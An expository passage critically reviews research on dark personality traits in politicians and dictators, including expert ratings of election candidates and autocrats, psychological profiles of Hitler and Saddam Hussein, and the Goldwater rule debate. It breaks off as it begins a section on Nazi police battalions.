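The formulas add another source of error. They accounted for 68 to 79 per cent of the differences in psychopathy scores among the students and prisoners Ross and colleagues studied, which is good for an indirect measure. But presidents are very different from these groups, and the psychopathy inventory relies on self-ratings, whereas the biographers rated someone else. The five broad traits also cover honesty and morality poorly, as Lilienfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so a president who was charming in public and ruthless in private may get a lower psychopathy score than he deserves.

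The boldness and narcissism scores also overlap by design because both are calculated from the same 30 numbers. They correlated at about 0.65 among presidents, and most of the links between narcissism and historians' ratings disappeared after Watts and colleagues controlled for boldness.

The comparison with the public includes every president up to 2009, so it has no sampling error on the presidents' side when used to describe those men. It is much less precise as evidence about the kind of person who tends to become president, because with 42 cases, chance alone could move each gap by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. An error of that size could reduce the narcissism gap from 0.78 to about 0.5, which is still substantial, but it could reduce the boldness gap from 0.42 to about 0.1.

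## Candidates in national elections rated by political scientists

The presidential ratings describe 42 men from one country, most of whom died long ago. Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, has used a similar method to study living politicians around the world. In his survey, NEGex, scholars rate the personalities of the leading candidates soon after a national election. *Dark Politics* (2024), a book by Nai and Jürgen Maier, gives the fullest account of the results and covers more than 100 elections. In an interview, *Some Like it Dark* (Krzyżanowska, 2024), Nai says the survey covers more than 200 politicians in over 80 countries. They include some autocrats, such as Vladimir Putin.

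### Who rates the candidates, and on what

*The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (Nai, 2019) covers 122 candidates in 55 elections held between June 2016 and March 2018. Usually a day or two after each vote, Nai wrote to academics who study elections or political communication, and about one in five replied. About three-quarters of the 1,022 experts who took part worked in the country whose election they rated. Candidates had six raters on average, though some had only two.

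The experts judged each dark trait from two statements, on a scale from 0 to 4. Nai, Martínez i Coma and Maier (2019), in *Donald Trump, Populism, and the Age of Extremes*, list what the statements covered:

- **Narcissism**: a desire for admiration, and a desire for attention.
- **Psychopathy**: an absence of remorse, and callousness or insensitivity.
- **Machiavellianism**: a readiness to manipulate people, and the use of flattery to get ahead.

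The two statements on psychopathy cover meanness but not boldness or impulsiveness, so a politician can't get a high score merely by being fearless. This makes the score easier to interpret than the questionnaire totals behind many claims about executives.

Like other very short scales, this one does not separate the traits well. Candidates' scores for Machiavellianism correlated at 0.74 with both narcissism and psychopathy, whereas no two traits correlated above 0.51 among the students who took the Short Dark Tetrad. The experts seem to have formed a general view of how unpleasant a candidate was and let it shape their ratings of every trait.

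The experts also disagreed with one another. In *Ripping the public apart?*, Nai, Ferreira Da Silva and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the survey and found that experts' answers about the same candidate typically varied by about one point on the 0-to-4 scale. With six experts, a candidate's average on one statement could easily be 0.4 points too high or too low, which is a large error when candidates' trait scores vary by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

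The ratings measure reputation, as Nai and his co-authors acknowledge. In the Trump study, they compared the scores of 53 candidates with descriptions of them in the press and in academic work, and found that the two usually matched. Students in Amsterdam also gave Trump almost the same profile as the experts (a correlation of 0.97). This shows that the experts' opinions are not unusual. But people who rely on the same sources can agree and still be wrong, as is also true of the presidents' biographers.

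### Votes

Candidates rated higher in psychopathy may do slightly better at the polls. In the 55 elections, each extra point on the psychopathy scale was associated with 4.2 more percentage points of the vote, according to Nai's regression table, though his text gives the figure as roughly 6. Incumbency was associated with nearly 10 more percentage points, and each extra point of conscientiousness with nearly 6. Narcissism and Machiavellianism had no detectable link with votes.

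The result for psychopathy is weak. Its p-value was 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points. Nai tested three dark traits. If none had an effect, chance would still produce at least one result this strong about a quarter of the time, assuming the tests were independent. The link also weakened when he measured electoral success in other ways or accounted for each country's region and economy.

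The statistical controls make the 4 points hard to interpret. Nai controlled for agreeableness, which correlated with psychopathy at −0.67. The estimate therefore compares callous candidates with others who seem just as quarrelsome and cold but feel more remorse, and few candidates can fit that description. He also controlled for candidates' appeals to fear, which were associated with a higher share of the vote. The Trump study found that candidates with higher psychopathy scores used such appeals more. If callous politicians win votes by frightening people, the estimate excludes those votes.

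The experts rated the more psychopathic candidates as less emotionally stable (a correlation of −0.57), and they did not rate boldness. Nai's data therefore do not support his suggested explanation that voters see a psychopathic candidate as bold, dominant and calm under pressure.

The experts also knew the result when they filled in the survey. A politician who has just won decisively may look more ruthless than one who has lost. Nai checked whether the link between personality and votes differed between winners and losers, and found that it didn't. This only slightly reduces the concern, because a good result could make a candidate seem tougher whether or not he came first.

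*Dark Politics*, which draws on more elections, finds that dark candidates have less appeal. The public at large tends to dislike them, but they appeal to voters who have dark traits themselves and to voters with populist attitudes. Nai and Maier also ran an experiment in which Americans judged an invented candidate, so knowing an election's result could not influence their judgments.

Nai found no difference between presidential and legislative elections in how personality related to votes, although dislike should be a bigger handicap in a contest between two candidates. Where many parties compete, a politician whom most people dislike can still do well, since 20 per cent of the vote may be enough to lead a large party.

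*Dark Politics* also reports that dark candidates are more likely to succeed if they are already in office. Nai suggested to Krzyżanowska that voters forgive a nasty incumbent who has shown he can deliver. The pattern could also arise because parties drop unpopular leaders before the next election, so that only the popular ones run again. The earlier analysis of 122 candidates found no significant difference between incumbents and challengers for any of the three dark traits, so the finding depends on the later data.

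These results do not cover how the candidates reached the ballot. The survey includes only the two or three leading contenders in each election. A few were independents, but most had already won a party's nomination or leadership. If dark traits help mainly in contests within parties, a study of votes will not detect that advantage.

### Trump, other populists and mainstream candidates

The survey's clearest pattern is that populists have darker reputations than other candidates. The Trump study compared Donald Trump with 21 other populists and 82 mainstream candidates in elections held between June 2016 and October 2017. It classified candidates as populists if earlier research had described them that way, meaning that they portray politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a corrupt elite. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

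| Trait | Trump | Other populists | Mainstream candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.91 | 3.13 | 2.51 |
| Psychopathy | 3.66 | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.44 | 2.52 | 2.03 |

On average, the populists scored about one standard deviation higher than mainstream candidates on psychopathy. Trump scored above the populists' average on all three traits, and had the highest scores of any populist on narcissism and Machiavellianism. Among the populists, only Nikola Gruevski, a former prime minister of Macedonia, and Arlene Foster of Northern Ireland scored higher than he did on psychopathy.

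Measured against the spread of scores among other populists, Trump was 1.8 standard deviations above their average on narcissism, 1.5 on Machiavellianism and 1.2 on psychopathy. Nai and colleagues, who call him an outlier among the outliers, overstate the narcissism gap at 2.4 standard deviations. They combined the spread of scores among the 21 populists with the spread of ratings among the 34 experts who rated Trump. The second spread measures disagreement about a single candidate, and it was small because nearly all the experts gave him the top mark, which made the gap look larger.

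The gap in ratings between populists and mainstream candidates may partly reflect the raters' expectations. The raters were political scientists, and scholars have long described populists as provocative and ill-mannered. An expert who already regards a candidate as a populist may expect callousness and rate the candidate accordingly.

### Do left-leaning experts mark down the right?

The experts in the 2019 analysis of 122 candidates leaned left, placing themselves on average at 4.3 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Those who rated the American candidates of 2016 were further left, at 3.6. In 2018 Wright and Tomlinson argued that such experts' left-wing views made them unreliable judges of Trump. They compared an earlier set of expert ratings with ratings by ordinary American voters. The experts considered Trump less conscientious and less agreeable than even Hillary Clinton's supporters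 did. They also scored him lower than politically moderate voters did on both traits and on emotional stability.

*Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?*, a reply by the team that ran the survey, describes a new survey of 200 American scholars after the 2018 midterm elections, and surveys of the American public and of Dutch students. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher left-leaning people rated Trump than right-leaning people did.

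| Trait | American scholars | American public | Dutch students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Psychopathy | 0.34 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.38 | 1.54 | 0.16 |

On these figures, politics influences scholars' ratings much less than the public's, at least for psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The reply concludes that American voters are too polarised to serve as a standard for judging experts. It also questions whether Wright and Tomlinson's moderates were moderate, since people who voted for neither Trump nor Clinton may have backed a candidate from a smaller party.

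However, the figures for scholars are too low. The formula used to calculate them is correct only when the two groups are the same size, but about 130 scholars leaned left and only 14 leaned right. Recalculating from the reported test results gives gaps of about 1.2 standard deviations for narcissism and 0.6 each for psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Voters are still far more divided than scholars on psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but about equally divided on narcissism.

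The gap between left-wing and right-wing scholars' ratings of Trump's narcissism is large relative to the scholars' overall disagreement but small in points, because nearly all of them put him close to the maximum. After controlling for other characteristics of the scholars, the researchers found that those on the far right rated his narcissism only about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than those on the far left. The reply also cites a 2018 study by Hyatt and others in which Trump's voters and Clinton's voters both saw him as highly narcissistic and psychopathic.

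A comparison between left-wing and right-wing scholars doesn't fully answer Wright and Tomlinson, who complained that experts as a group were too harsh. If academics of all political views dislike Trump's manner, their ratings will agree but may still be unfair to him. The Dutch students' ratings are better evidence, because they were close to the experts' and the students have little stake in American politics. But the students knew Trump mostly through the media, which may have given nearly all of them the same impression.

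For other candidates, the evidence against bias is weaker. In the Trump study, Nai and colleagues tested whether experts' politics predicted the scores they gave to all candidates together, and found almost no effect. This test would miss the bias critics have in mind, because if left-wing experts are too harsh on right-wing candidates and too kind to left-wing ones, the two errors cancel out. Nai told Krzyżanowska that *Dark Politics* uses a statistical adjustment for experts' ideology. Such an adjustment can only correct for differences among the participating experts, so it would not remove a prejudice they all share.

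Some of the scores are what the critics would predict. Among the populists in the Trump study, Geert Wilders and Alexander Gauland on the right each scored 3.58 for psychopathy. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon of France scored 1.96, Michelle O'Neill of Northern Ireland 1.90 and Albin Kurti of Kosovo 1.33, no higher than the average mainstream candidate. The left-wing populist Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua is an exception at 3.50. The pattern could reflect bias or a real difference, and the sample is too small to tell which. Nai told Krzyżanowska that in the larger dataset, left-wing and right-wing populists are equally dark.

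### Hostility between voters, and conduct in office

A leader with a dark reputation might also make voters more hostile to one another. In *Ripping the public apart?*, Nai and colleagues matched the ratings of 91 candidates in 40 elections with surveys of about 34,000 voters. They measured hostility by how much more each voter liked their own party's leader than the leaders of other parties.

Voters whose own party had a darker candidate were no more hostile overall. Only those ideologically very close to that candidate were more hostile. Among voters further from their party's candidate, darker traits went with less hostility, perhaps because these voters disliked their own leader and so felt less distance from the others. The personality of the candidate voters liked least had no such link with hostility.

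The sample included only people who felt close to a party, so the finding does not cover uncommitted voters. It also does not show that the candidates caused the hostility, because party members who already detest their opponents may choose an aggressive leader.

*Dark Politics* also reports that when dark candidates won, their countries had slightly better economic performance in the following year, but political rights tended to shrink. Countries that had elected darker leaders before the Covid-19 pandemic also had higher death rates in its first six months. Nai describes these results as preliminary. If voters turn to ruthless leaders when their democracy is already in trouble, political rights might have declined whoever won.

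### Comparing politicians with the public

The survey can't show that politicians have darker personalities than other people, because the experts rated only candidates. The average candidate in the 2019 analysis scored 2.70 for narcissism and 2.12 for psychopathy. Both scores are above 2, the middle of the scale, but the average citizen's score is unknown. Nai told Krzyżanowska that narcissism is very prevalent in politics, which is plausible, but his data only show that experts agree with statements about candidates wanting attention. Candidates have to seek attention to win an election, so the experts might give even a modest person a high score during a campaign.

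Politicians' self-ratings are easier to compare with the public's, since ordinary people can answer the same questions. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?*, surveyed candidates in six German state elections in 2021 and 2022. They invited 3,842 people, and 43.5 per cent took part. The candidates rated six statements covering spitefulness and the dark triad on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average was 2.50, below the midpoint of 3.

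Maier and colleagues conclude that the candidates scored clearly higher than citizens. They compare the candidates with German students from a separate study, whose averages were about 0.5 to 0.7 points lower. This difference, close to a full standard deviation, would be large if both groups had answered the same questions, but the students filled in other, longer questionnaires on the dark core of personality. The researchers had designed the candidates' six statements to be inoffensive so that politicians would not abandon the survey, and people agree more readily with mild statements than with harsh ones.

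Some of the statements also mean something different to a politician. A student who agrees with "I want my rivals to fail" may be spiteful, but a candidate can hardly avoid wanting this in an election. Another statement is that people should hide some things to protect their reputation, which is ordinary advice for anyone whom journalists follow. For a fair comparison, both groups would need to answer the same questions, and the questions could not describe a politician's job. Maier and colleagues themselves call for representative surveys of the electorate.

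The same researchers say that the German candidates were "somewhat" less dark than top politicians worldwide, citing an average of 2.6 that Nai reported for 49 leading candidates. But that figure is on a scale from 0 to 4, on which the Germans would average 1.5, so the gap is large. Prominent politicians may really be darker than people running for a state parliament, more than a third of whom stood for small parties without seats. It is at least as likely that the gap arises because experts judge politicians more harshly than politicians judge themselves.

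The German sample shows no sign that dark traits helped candidates win. Elected candidates scored 0.13 points lower than defeated ones, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for broader personality traits. Sitting members scored about the same as challengers, although they were less likely to answer the survey. Candidates further to the right rated themselves as darker, with a difference of about half a point between the two ends of the political spectrum. Because these are self-ratings, they are useful evidence in the dispute over expert bias.

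Surveys of Danish politicians and American state legislators have measured broad personality traits rather than dark ones. Maier and colleagues report that the Danish politicians tended to credit themselves with more socially desirable traits than ordinary citizens did, though apparently without exaggerating more. This is some evidence against the idea that politicians are unusually dark, but people who need votes have good reason to practise appearing likeable. A 2011 study by Best, which Maier and colleagues also cite, found that politicians scored below citizens on some traits that most people consider desirable. The American findings that Nai and Maier cite compare legislators only with one another. More extraverted legislators were keener to seek higher office, and conservatives were less agreeable than liberals.

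## Dictators and other autocrats

The expert survey of election candidates also produced the first systematic comparison of autocratic leaders with other politicians. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) compared 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Rodrigo Duterte, with 143 other candidates. More than 1,800 scholars took part, and about six rated each leader. Nai and Toros describe the 14 as leaders of electoral democracies who won power in elections, so the results may not apply to dictators who seized power in a coup or inherited it.

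### Fourteen elected strongmen

The table gives average scores on the survey's 0-to-4 scale. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the autocrats' average was above each comparison group's.

| Trait | Autocrats | All others | Right-wing others | Gap from all others | Gap from right-wing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
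| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The table gives gaps recalculated from Nai and Toros's test results. The gaps they published are smaller, from about 0.5 to 0.7, because they used the same formula that understated the gaps in the study of scholars' views of Trump.

The comparison with the 59 right-wing leaders is fairer, because Nai and Toros included only right-wing autocrats and the raters leaned left. It removes any part of the gaps that comes from the autocrats being right-wing or from raters' dislike of the right. The remaining gaps are substantial, though the one for Machiavellianism falls just short of statistical significance.

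Nai and Toros chose the 14 autocrats themselves, rather than asking the raters, from successful politicians whom observers often describe as autocrats. They mostly cite newspaper articles as evidence. For Narendra Modi of India, they cite an article about "India's strongman PM" appearing on a wilderness survival programme.

This method probably put some autocratic politicians in the comparison group. Geert Wilders and Alexander Gauland did not qualify for the 14 because they had not gained national power, and Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua did not qualify because he is on the left. All three had very high psychopathy scores in Nai's earlier study. If they were in the comparison group, the true gap is larger than it looks.

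The raters' knowledge of each leader's record works in the opposite direction. A scholar deciding whether Duterte lacks remorse knows that he has admitted to extrajudicial killings. Nikola Gruevski, who had the highest psychopathy score of the 14, resigned over a scandal involving mass wiretapping and the alleged cover-up of a murder. Nai and Toros point out that they classified the leaders independently of the ratings, but the classification and the ratings draw on the same public reputations. Some of the 14 had also governed for years, so the scores cannot separate the traits that brought them to power from any effect of holding it.

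As in Nai's earlier study, the ratings may largely reflect one general opinion of each leader. More than half the variation across the eight traits lay along a single dimension, with agreeable, conscientious and calm leaders at one end and dark ones at the other. All of the 14 autocrats except Serzh Sargsyan of Armenia were towards the dark end. The survey did not ask about sadism, the trait people most often attribute to tyrants.

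### Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il

Frederick Coolidge, Daniel Segal and their colleagues at the University of Colorado did measure sadism, in three men whose rule was far more violent. They used the Coolidge Axis II Inventory, whose 225 statements cover the personality disorders psychiatrists recognise and two others they once considered recognising. In one version, an informant rates how true each statement is of someone else. The resulting scales have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 70 or more may indicate a disorder.

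| | Adolf Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 historians | 11 Iraqis who knew him | 1 South Korean psychiatrist |
| Typical agreement between raters | 0.55 | 0.57 | – |
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |

For the Hitler profile in *Understanding Madmen*, Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007) wrote to 19 academics who had published on him. Five completed the inventory and three declined, one because he felt he was guessing too much. The paper's main figure for agreement is 0.72, but this covers all 38 of the inventory's scales, including ones for memory and language problems. Agreement on the 14 personality disorders was 0.55, and one historian's ratings had little in common with those of three of the other four. Coolidge had earlier tried the method on his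 grandmother, ten years after her death, and her three daughters' ratings agreed at 0.56.

The profile of Saddam has the best informants, because they had known him for a median of 24 years. Coolidge and Segal (2009), in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, describe all these informants as former Iraqi nationals, so many may have had reasons to hate him. Loyalties can strongly affect such judgments. In *Voters’ Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, voters tended to see psychopathy in the candidate they had rejected and none in the one they preferred. Coolidge and colleagues suggest asking Nazi sympathisers to rate Hitler as well, which would be a good test, but they did not do it.

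The profile of Kim is the weakest, since it rests on one man's opinion of him. Coolidge and Segal acknowledge that they do not know how biased the man was, or whether statements written for Americans suit a North Korean. They still use the man's answers to suggest how diplomats should negotiate with Kim over nuclear weapons.

All three men scored highest on the same six disorders, the four in the table and two marked by detachment and odd thinking. Coolidge and Segal regard this as a distinctive pattern among dictators. But they did not compare the three with ordinary politicians, or with hated leaders who have killed nobody. Informants might describe any hated ruler in much the same way.

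The inventory's other results give some reason to suspect this. Saddam scored 89.9 for psychotic thinking, four standard deviations above average. But the psychiatrist Jerrold Post, who prepared a profile of him for a congressional committee, found no evidence of a psychotic disorder. *Explaining Saddam* (Post, 1990) describes him as patient and a "judicious political calculator". Among the clinical syndromes, Hitler scored highest for post-traumatic stress, but Coolidge and colleagues concede that this scale may measure general maladjustment. The sadism scale could have a similar problem.

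A high sadism score also does not necessarily mean that the person enjoys cruelty. The American Psychiatric Association listed sadistic personality disorder in an appendix to its 1987 manual and later dropped it. A diagnosis required four of eight criteria, only one of which was taking pleasure in suffering. A dictator could therefore qualify without enjoying cruelty, by using violence to dominate people, humiliating them in public, punishing them unusually harshly and frightening them into obedience.

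### Did they enjoy it?

A ruler who uses torture only to stay in power has a reason to stop once people obey, but a ruler who enjoys it doesn't. The clearest sign of enjoyment would be watching people suffer, or asking for the details, in private, where this could not frighten anyone. Other signs would be cruelty that served no purpose and cruelty that he continued even though it was damaging his own plans.

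Manfred Kets de Vries, a professor of leadership at the business school INSEAD, argues that Saddam Hussein was a sadist. *Entering the Inner Theatre of a Despot* (Kets de Vries, 2003) traces his sadism first to a violent stepfather and ridicule from other children, which it argues taught him to prefer hurting people to being helpless. As a young man, Saddam tortured prisoners in Baghdad's Palace of the End. Kets de Vries writes that many contemporaries remarked on the pleasure Saddam took in his cruelties, which, if true, would make him a sadist in the ordinary sense of the word.

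The detailed examples are better evidence of cruelty than of pleasure:

- In July 1979, just after becoming president, Saddam denounced 60 senior party members as traitors at a meeting, wiped away tears, and later had 22 of them sentenced to death. He gave fellow party members the guns to shoot them, and sent a film of the event to senior officials.
- When he learned that a general, Omar al-Hazzaa, had criticised him, he had the general's tongue cut out before the execution. He did the same to the general's sons and forced their wives to watch.
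- During the war with Iran, he asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down temporarily. According to Post, Saddam sent the minister's body back to his wife in pieces.

All these acts had an audience, and Post adds that the remaining ministers unanimously insisted that Saddam stay in power. Post's explanation is that Saddam used aggression as a tool and could reverse course when it failed. *Psychological Profile of Saddam Hussein* (Immelman, 2003) instead describes him as too self-absorbed to be moved by anyone's suffering. This also conflicts with Kets de Vries's view, since a sadist is not indifferent to suffering.

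Kets de Vries's interpretation is almost impossible to disprove because he treats a sadist's apparent kindness as play-acting, so evidence that Saddam cared about his subjects cannot count against the diagnosis. The facts of Saddam's life are also uncertain. Kets de Vries admits that truth and distortion are hard to separate in accounts of it, and he and Post disagree on whether Saddam left home at eight or at about ten.

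Saddam's cruelty sometimes harmed his own interests. Post argues that by killing his critics, Saddam lost honest advice that might have prevented serious miscalculations. But a ruler who got no pleasure from killing could make the same mistake. There is overwhelming evidence that Saddam was extremely callous, but the evidence that he enjoyed killing is mostly hearsay.

Joseph Stalin, whom Saddam studied and admired, ordered many of his killings on paper. In 1937 and 1938 he and his closest colleagues signed hundreds of lists condemning about 40,000 people, most of them to death. Killing this way gave him little opportunity to see his victims suffer, but he sometimes took a personal interest in their suffering. His successor Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that Stalin had personally ordered interrogators to beat a group of doctors he suspected of a plot.

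Alexander Orlov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected, wrote that the head of Stalin's bodyguard entertained Stalin at dinner by imitating the former party leader Grigory Zinoviev begging for his life, and that Stalin laughed uncontrollably. If the story is true, it is strong evidence that Stalin enjoyed cruelty, because he did not need to frighten anyone at that dinner. But Orlov was in Spain at the time and had the story second-hand. Khrushchev had taken part in the terror himself, so he also had a motive to blame Stalin.

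Stalin's purge of the army is weaker evidence of sadism. It deprived him of thousands of officers shortly before the war with Germany, but he may have ordered it only because he feared a coup.

Pol Pot, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, showed much less sign of enjoying cruelty. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died under his government from execution, hunger, overwork and disease. Yet David Chandler's biography *Brother Number One* reports that people who had met him described him as gentle and soft-spoken. In 1997 he told the journalist Nate Thayer that his conscience was clear.

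Pol Pot's rule shows that self-defeating cruelty is a poor test of sadism. His purges killed many of his own experienced commanders before Vietnam invaded and overthrew him, but fear of traitors or faith in a revolution can make a ruler persist with killing that harms him. Private enjoyment of cruelty is much better evidence, though Pol Pot's gentle manner does not reveal what he felt in private. Few people see a dictator in private, and many of those who do are afraid of him or later want to clear their own names. Some of the subordinates who carried out the violence may have enjoyed it even if the ruler did not.

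### Explaining crimes by a character inferred from them

If the only evidence that a ruler was a sadist is that he ordered atrocities, his sadism cannot explain why he ordered them. An extreme example of this circular reasoning is the "dangerous leader disorder" that the psychologist J. D. Mayer proposed in 1993. As Coolidge and colleagues describe it, the signs include killing rivals, committing genocide, running a secret police force and condoning torture. Mayer found that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam met far more of the criteria than Churchill, Eisenhower and the elder George Bush, but this was almost inevitable because the criteria include the crimes for which the three dictators are notorious.

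The personality inventory is less circular, since it includes statements about everyday behaviour. Even so, Coolidge and colleagues predicted that Hitler would score high for antisocial and sadistic disorders because of his callous disregard for human life. To exclude his later crimes, they asked the historians to describe him only as he was between the ages of 18 and 43, before he became chancellor. But the historians, like the presidents' biographers, knew what came later, and Coolidge and colleagues admit that separating the two periods was probably impossible.

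Inferring character from conduct is still reasonable. A man who repeatedly has his critics' families killed is callous, even if he is kind at home. But if the killings are the only evidence of his callousness, it is a mistake to treat callousness as a separate cause of them. Reports of how he treated friends, colleagues or animals before he had power would be better evidence, especially if written down at the time. The Iraqis who rated Saddam may have remembered such things, but their scores do not show which memories they used.

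Researchers also tend to study dictators known for their crimes, just as they tend to study founders known for their scandals. They are unlikely to write a psychological profile of a dictator who jails a few opponents and retires abroad. Kets de Vries nevertheless treats Saddam as representative of all despots. Even if Hitler, Saddam and Kim were all sadists, this would not show whether most dictators are, or whether the rivals they defeated were any less sadistic.

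Such case studies continue to appear. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* (2025) compares Hitler, Putin and Trump, and cites earlier work on the narcissism of rulers including Stalin and Napoleon. It also lists a "Roman Emperor Suetonius Caligula", combining the names of the emperor and the historian Suetonius. Suetonius was born decades after Caligula died, and his hostile biography is a main source for the emperor's cruelty. Psychologists who diagnose long-dead tyrants often depend on late, hostile sources like this one.

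Nai and Toros avoid part of this problem because their survey covers the leading candidates in each election, whether or not they became notorious. A historical study could similarly include every ruler of a group of countries and give raters accounts of the rulers' early lives with the names removed, as Simonton did for American presidents.

### The Goldwater rule

Many psychiatrists think their profession should not produce such profiles. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017), 2,417 replied and 1,189 called him unfit, about half of those who replied and less than a tenth of those asked. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against *Fact*.

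In 1973 the association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law quotes it, psychiatrists may not offer a professional opinion on someone unless they have examined the person and have proper authorisation. The association's reasons are that the person has not consented, that a diagnosis without an examination departs from accepted methods, and that such comments can stigmatise people with mental illness. In 2017 it clarified that the rule covers every professional opinion, including a statement that someone has no disorder. On that reading, the rule would cover Post's view that Saddam was not psychotic.

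*The Goldwater Rule* (Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam, 2017) makes the strongest reply, arguing that the rule rests on doubtful science because interviews are less reliable than psychiatrists assume and other sources can be valid. Emory University's *Goldwater Rule 'gagging' psychiatrists no longer relevant, analysis finds* (2017) gives relatives and friends, biographies, recorded interviews and social media as examples of such sources. People also try to make a good impression when a psychiatrist interviews them, and a dictator would have strong reason to do so. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam add that no similar rule binds psychologists, who may in some cases have a duty to inform the public. But Lilienfeld cautions that being able to make a reasonably valid diagnosis from a distance does not mean that one should.

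This reply best supports the dictator profiles whose informants knew the person well, as Saddam's did. Even then, informants can disagree with the person's own account. When Coolidge and two co-workers tested the inventory on ordinary married people, spouses' ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.51 and friends' at 0.36. The five historians, by contrast, had never met Hitler and relied on documents and other people's memories.

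Profiles can also be judged by how well they predict what a ruler will do. In December 1990 Post told Congress that Saddam would leave Kuwait only if he could keep his power and dignity and faced a credible threat of force. Saddam stayed past the United Nations deadline, and an American-led coalition drove his army out. Post was right that Saddam cared more about survival than martyrdom, but he had also warned that Saddam might fight if cornered, so the profile would have fitted whether he withdrew or fought. The foreign-policy scholar Walter Russell Mead was more sceptical of such work, telling History News Network that he sometimes does not know why he does things himself.

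The ethical dispute over publicly diagnosing leaders continues. MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026) reports a declaration to that effect by a group of physicians. The Goldwater rule governs what psychiatrists may say in public, but a diagnosis that breaks it can still be correct. Its consent requirement would rule out almost any professional assessment of dictators, since few would agree to one and even fewer would let a psychiatrist publish the result.

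## Torturers, camp guards and other agents of state violence

Dictators leave most of the torture and killing to other people. Some historians and psychologists believe these people are mostly ordinary, and that orders, training and habit make them cruel. Others believe the work attracts people who are already cruel, or that superiors choose such people for it. Hardly anyone has tested guards or torturers before they started the work, so nearly all the evidence comes from afterwards.

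### Sadism in the laboratory

Some people who have never taken part in an atrocity enjoy hurting others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadism* describes two experiments on this by Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus. In the first, the researchers claimed to be studying job preferences and offered volunteers four unpleasant tasks. Those who chose to kill bugs got three live pill bugs, named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a coffee grinder modified to make a loud crunch. The grinder did not harm the bugs.

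Of the 71 people who chose a task, 19 (27 per cent) chose to kill the bugs, 19 to help someone else kill them, 24 to clean a dirty toilet and nine to put a hand in ice water. People who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing, even after the researchers accounted for the other three dark traits. Among the high scorers, those who used the grinder reported more pleasure than those who chose another task. Many people would rather kill an insect than scrub a toilet, so the 27 per cent figure does not measure how common sadism is.

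The second experiment separates sadism from indifference more clearly. Volunteers played a computer game against an opponent who never retaliated, and could blast the opponent with noise whenever they won. People with any of the dark traits did so when it took no extra effort, but only the sadists were willing to complete a dull counting task first.

Indifference and sadism are harder to tell apart outside the laboratory. An indifferent interrogator and a sadistic one may behave identically if both are ordered to torture every prisoner for a week, so an atrocity alone does not show which kind of person committed it. *Sadism*, a review by the psychologist Lucy Foulkes, similarly concludes that the trait is clearly linked to cruel behaviour but that its exact role is hard to establish.

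An interrogator may also want prisoners to suffer because he thinks they deserve it. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) counts this as sadism even if the interrogator gets no pleasure from it, a wider definition than most psychologists use. The wider definition matters for state violence because governments usually tell their agents that the victims are traitors or murderers, and an agent who believes this may be merciless to prisoners but kind to everyone else.

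### The Nuremberg inkblots

In 1945 and 1946 the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave senior Nazis on trial at Nuremberg the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in a series of inkblots. Kelley thought the defendants were fairly ordinary men, while Gilbert thought several were psychopathic or otherwise disturbed. In *The Nuremberg Mind* (1975), Florence Miale and Michael Selzer sided with Gilbert, but they knew whose answers they were reading.

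In 1976, the psychologist Molly Harrower mixed some of the Nazis' Rorschach records from Nuremberg with other people's and asked Rorschach experts to judge them without knowing whose they were. The experts could not pick out the Nazis. In *The Quest for the Nazi Personality* (1995), Eric Zillmer, Harrower and two colleagues re-scored the Nuremberg records with a more standardised method. They also analysed about 200 records from lower-ranking men tried in Denmark, and found no personality that the Nazis had in common.

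The blind test suggests that Miale and Selzer's knowledge of the defendants' crimes influenced how they interpreted the inkblot answers. It is much weaker evidence that the Nazis were no more sadistic than other people, because inkblots are a poor measure of sadism. A group can also contain far more sadists than usual without having one shared personality. And most of the Nuremberg defendants were ministers, generals and officials who had ordered or organised killings that other men carried out.

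### A police battalion and the camp guards

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is about Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg who were too old for the army. In occupied Poland they shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the death camp at Treblinka. Browning worked from interrogations of 210 of the men by West German prosecutors in the 1960s.

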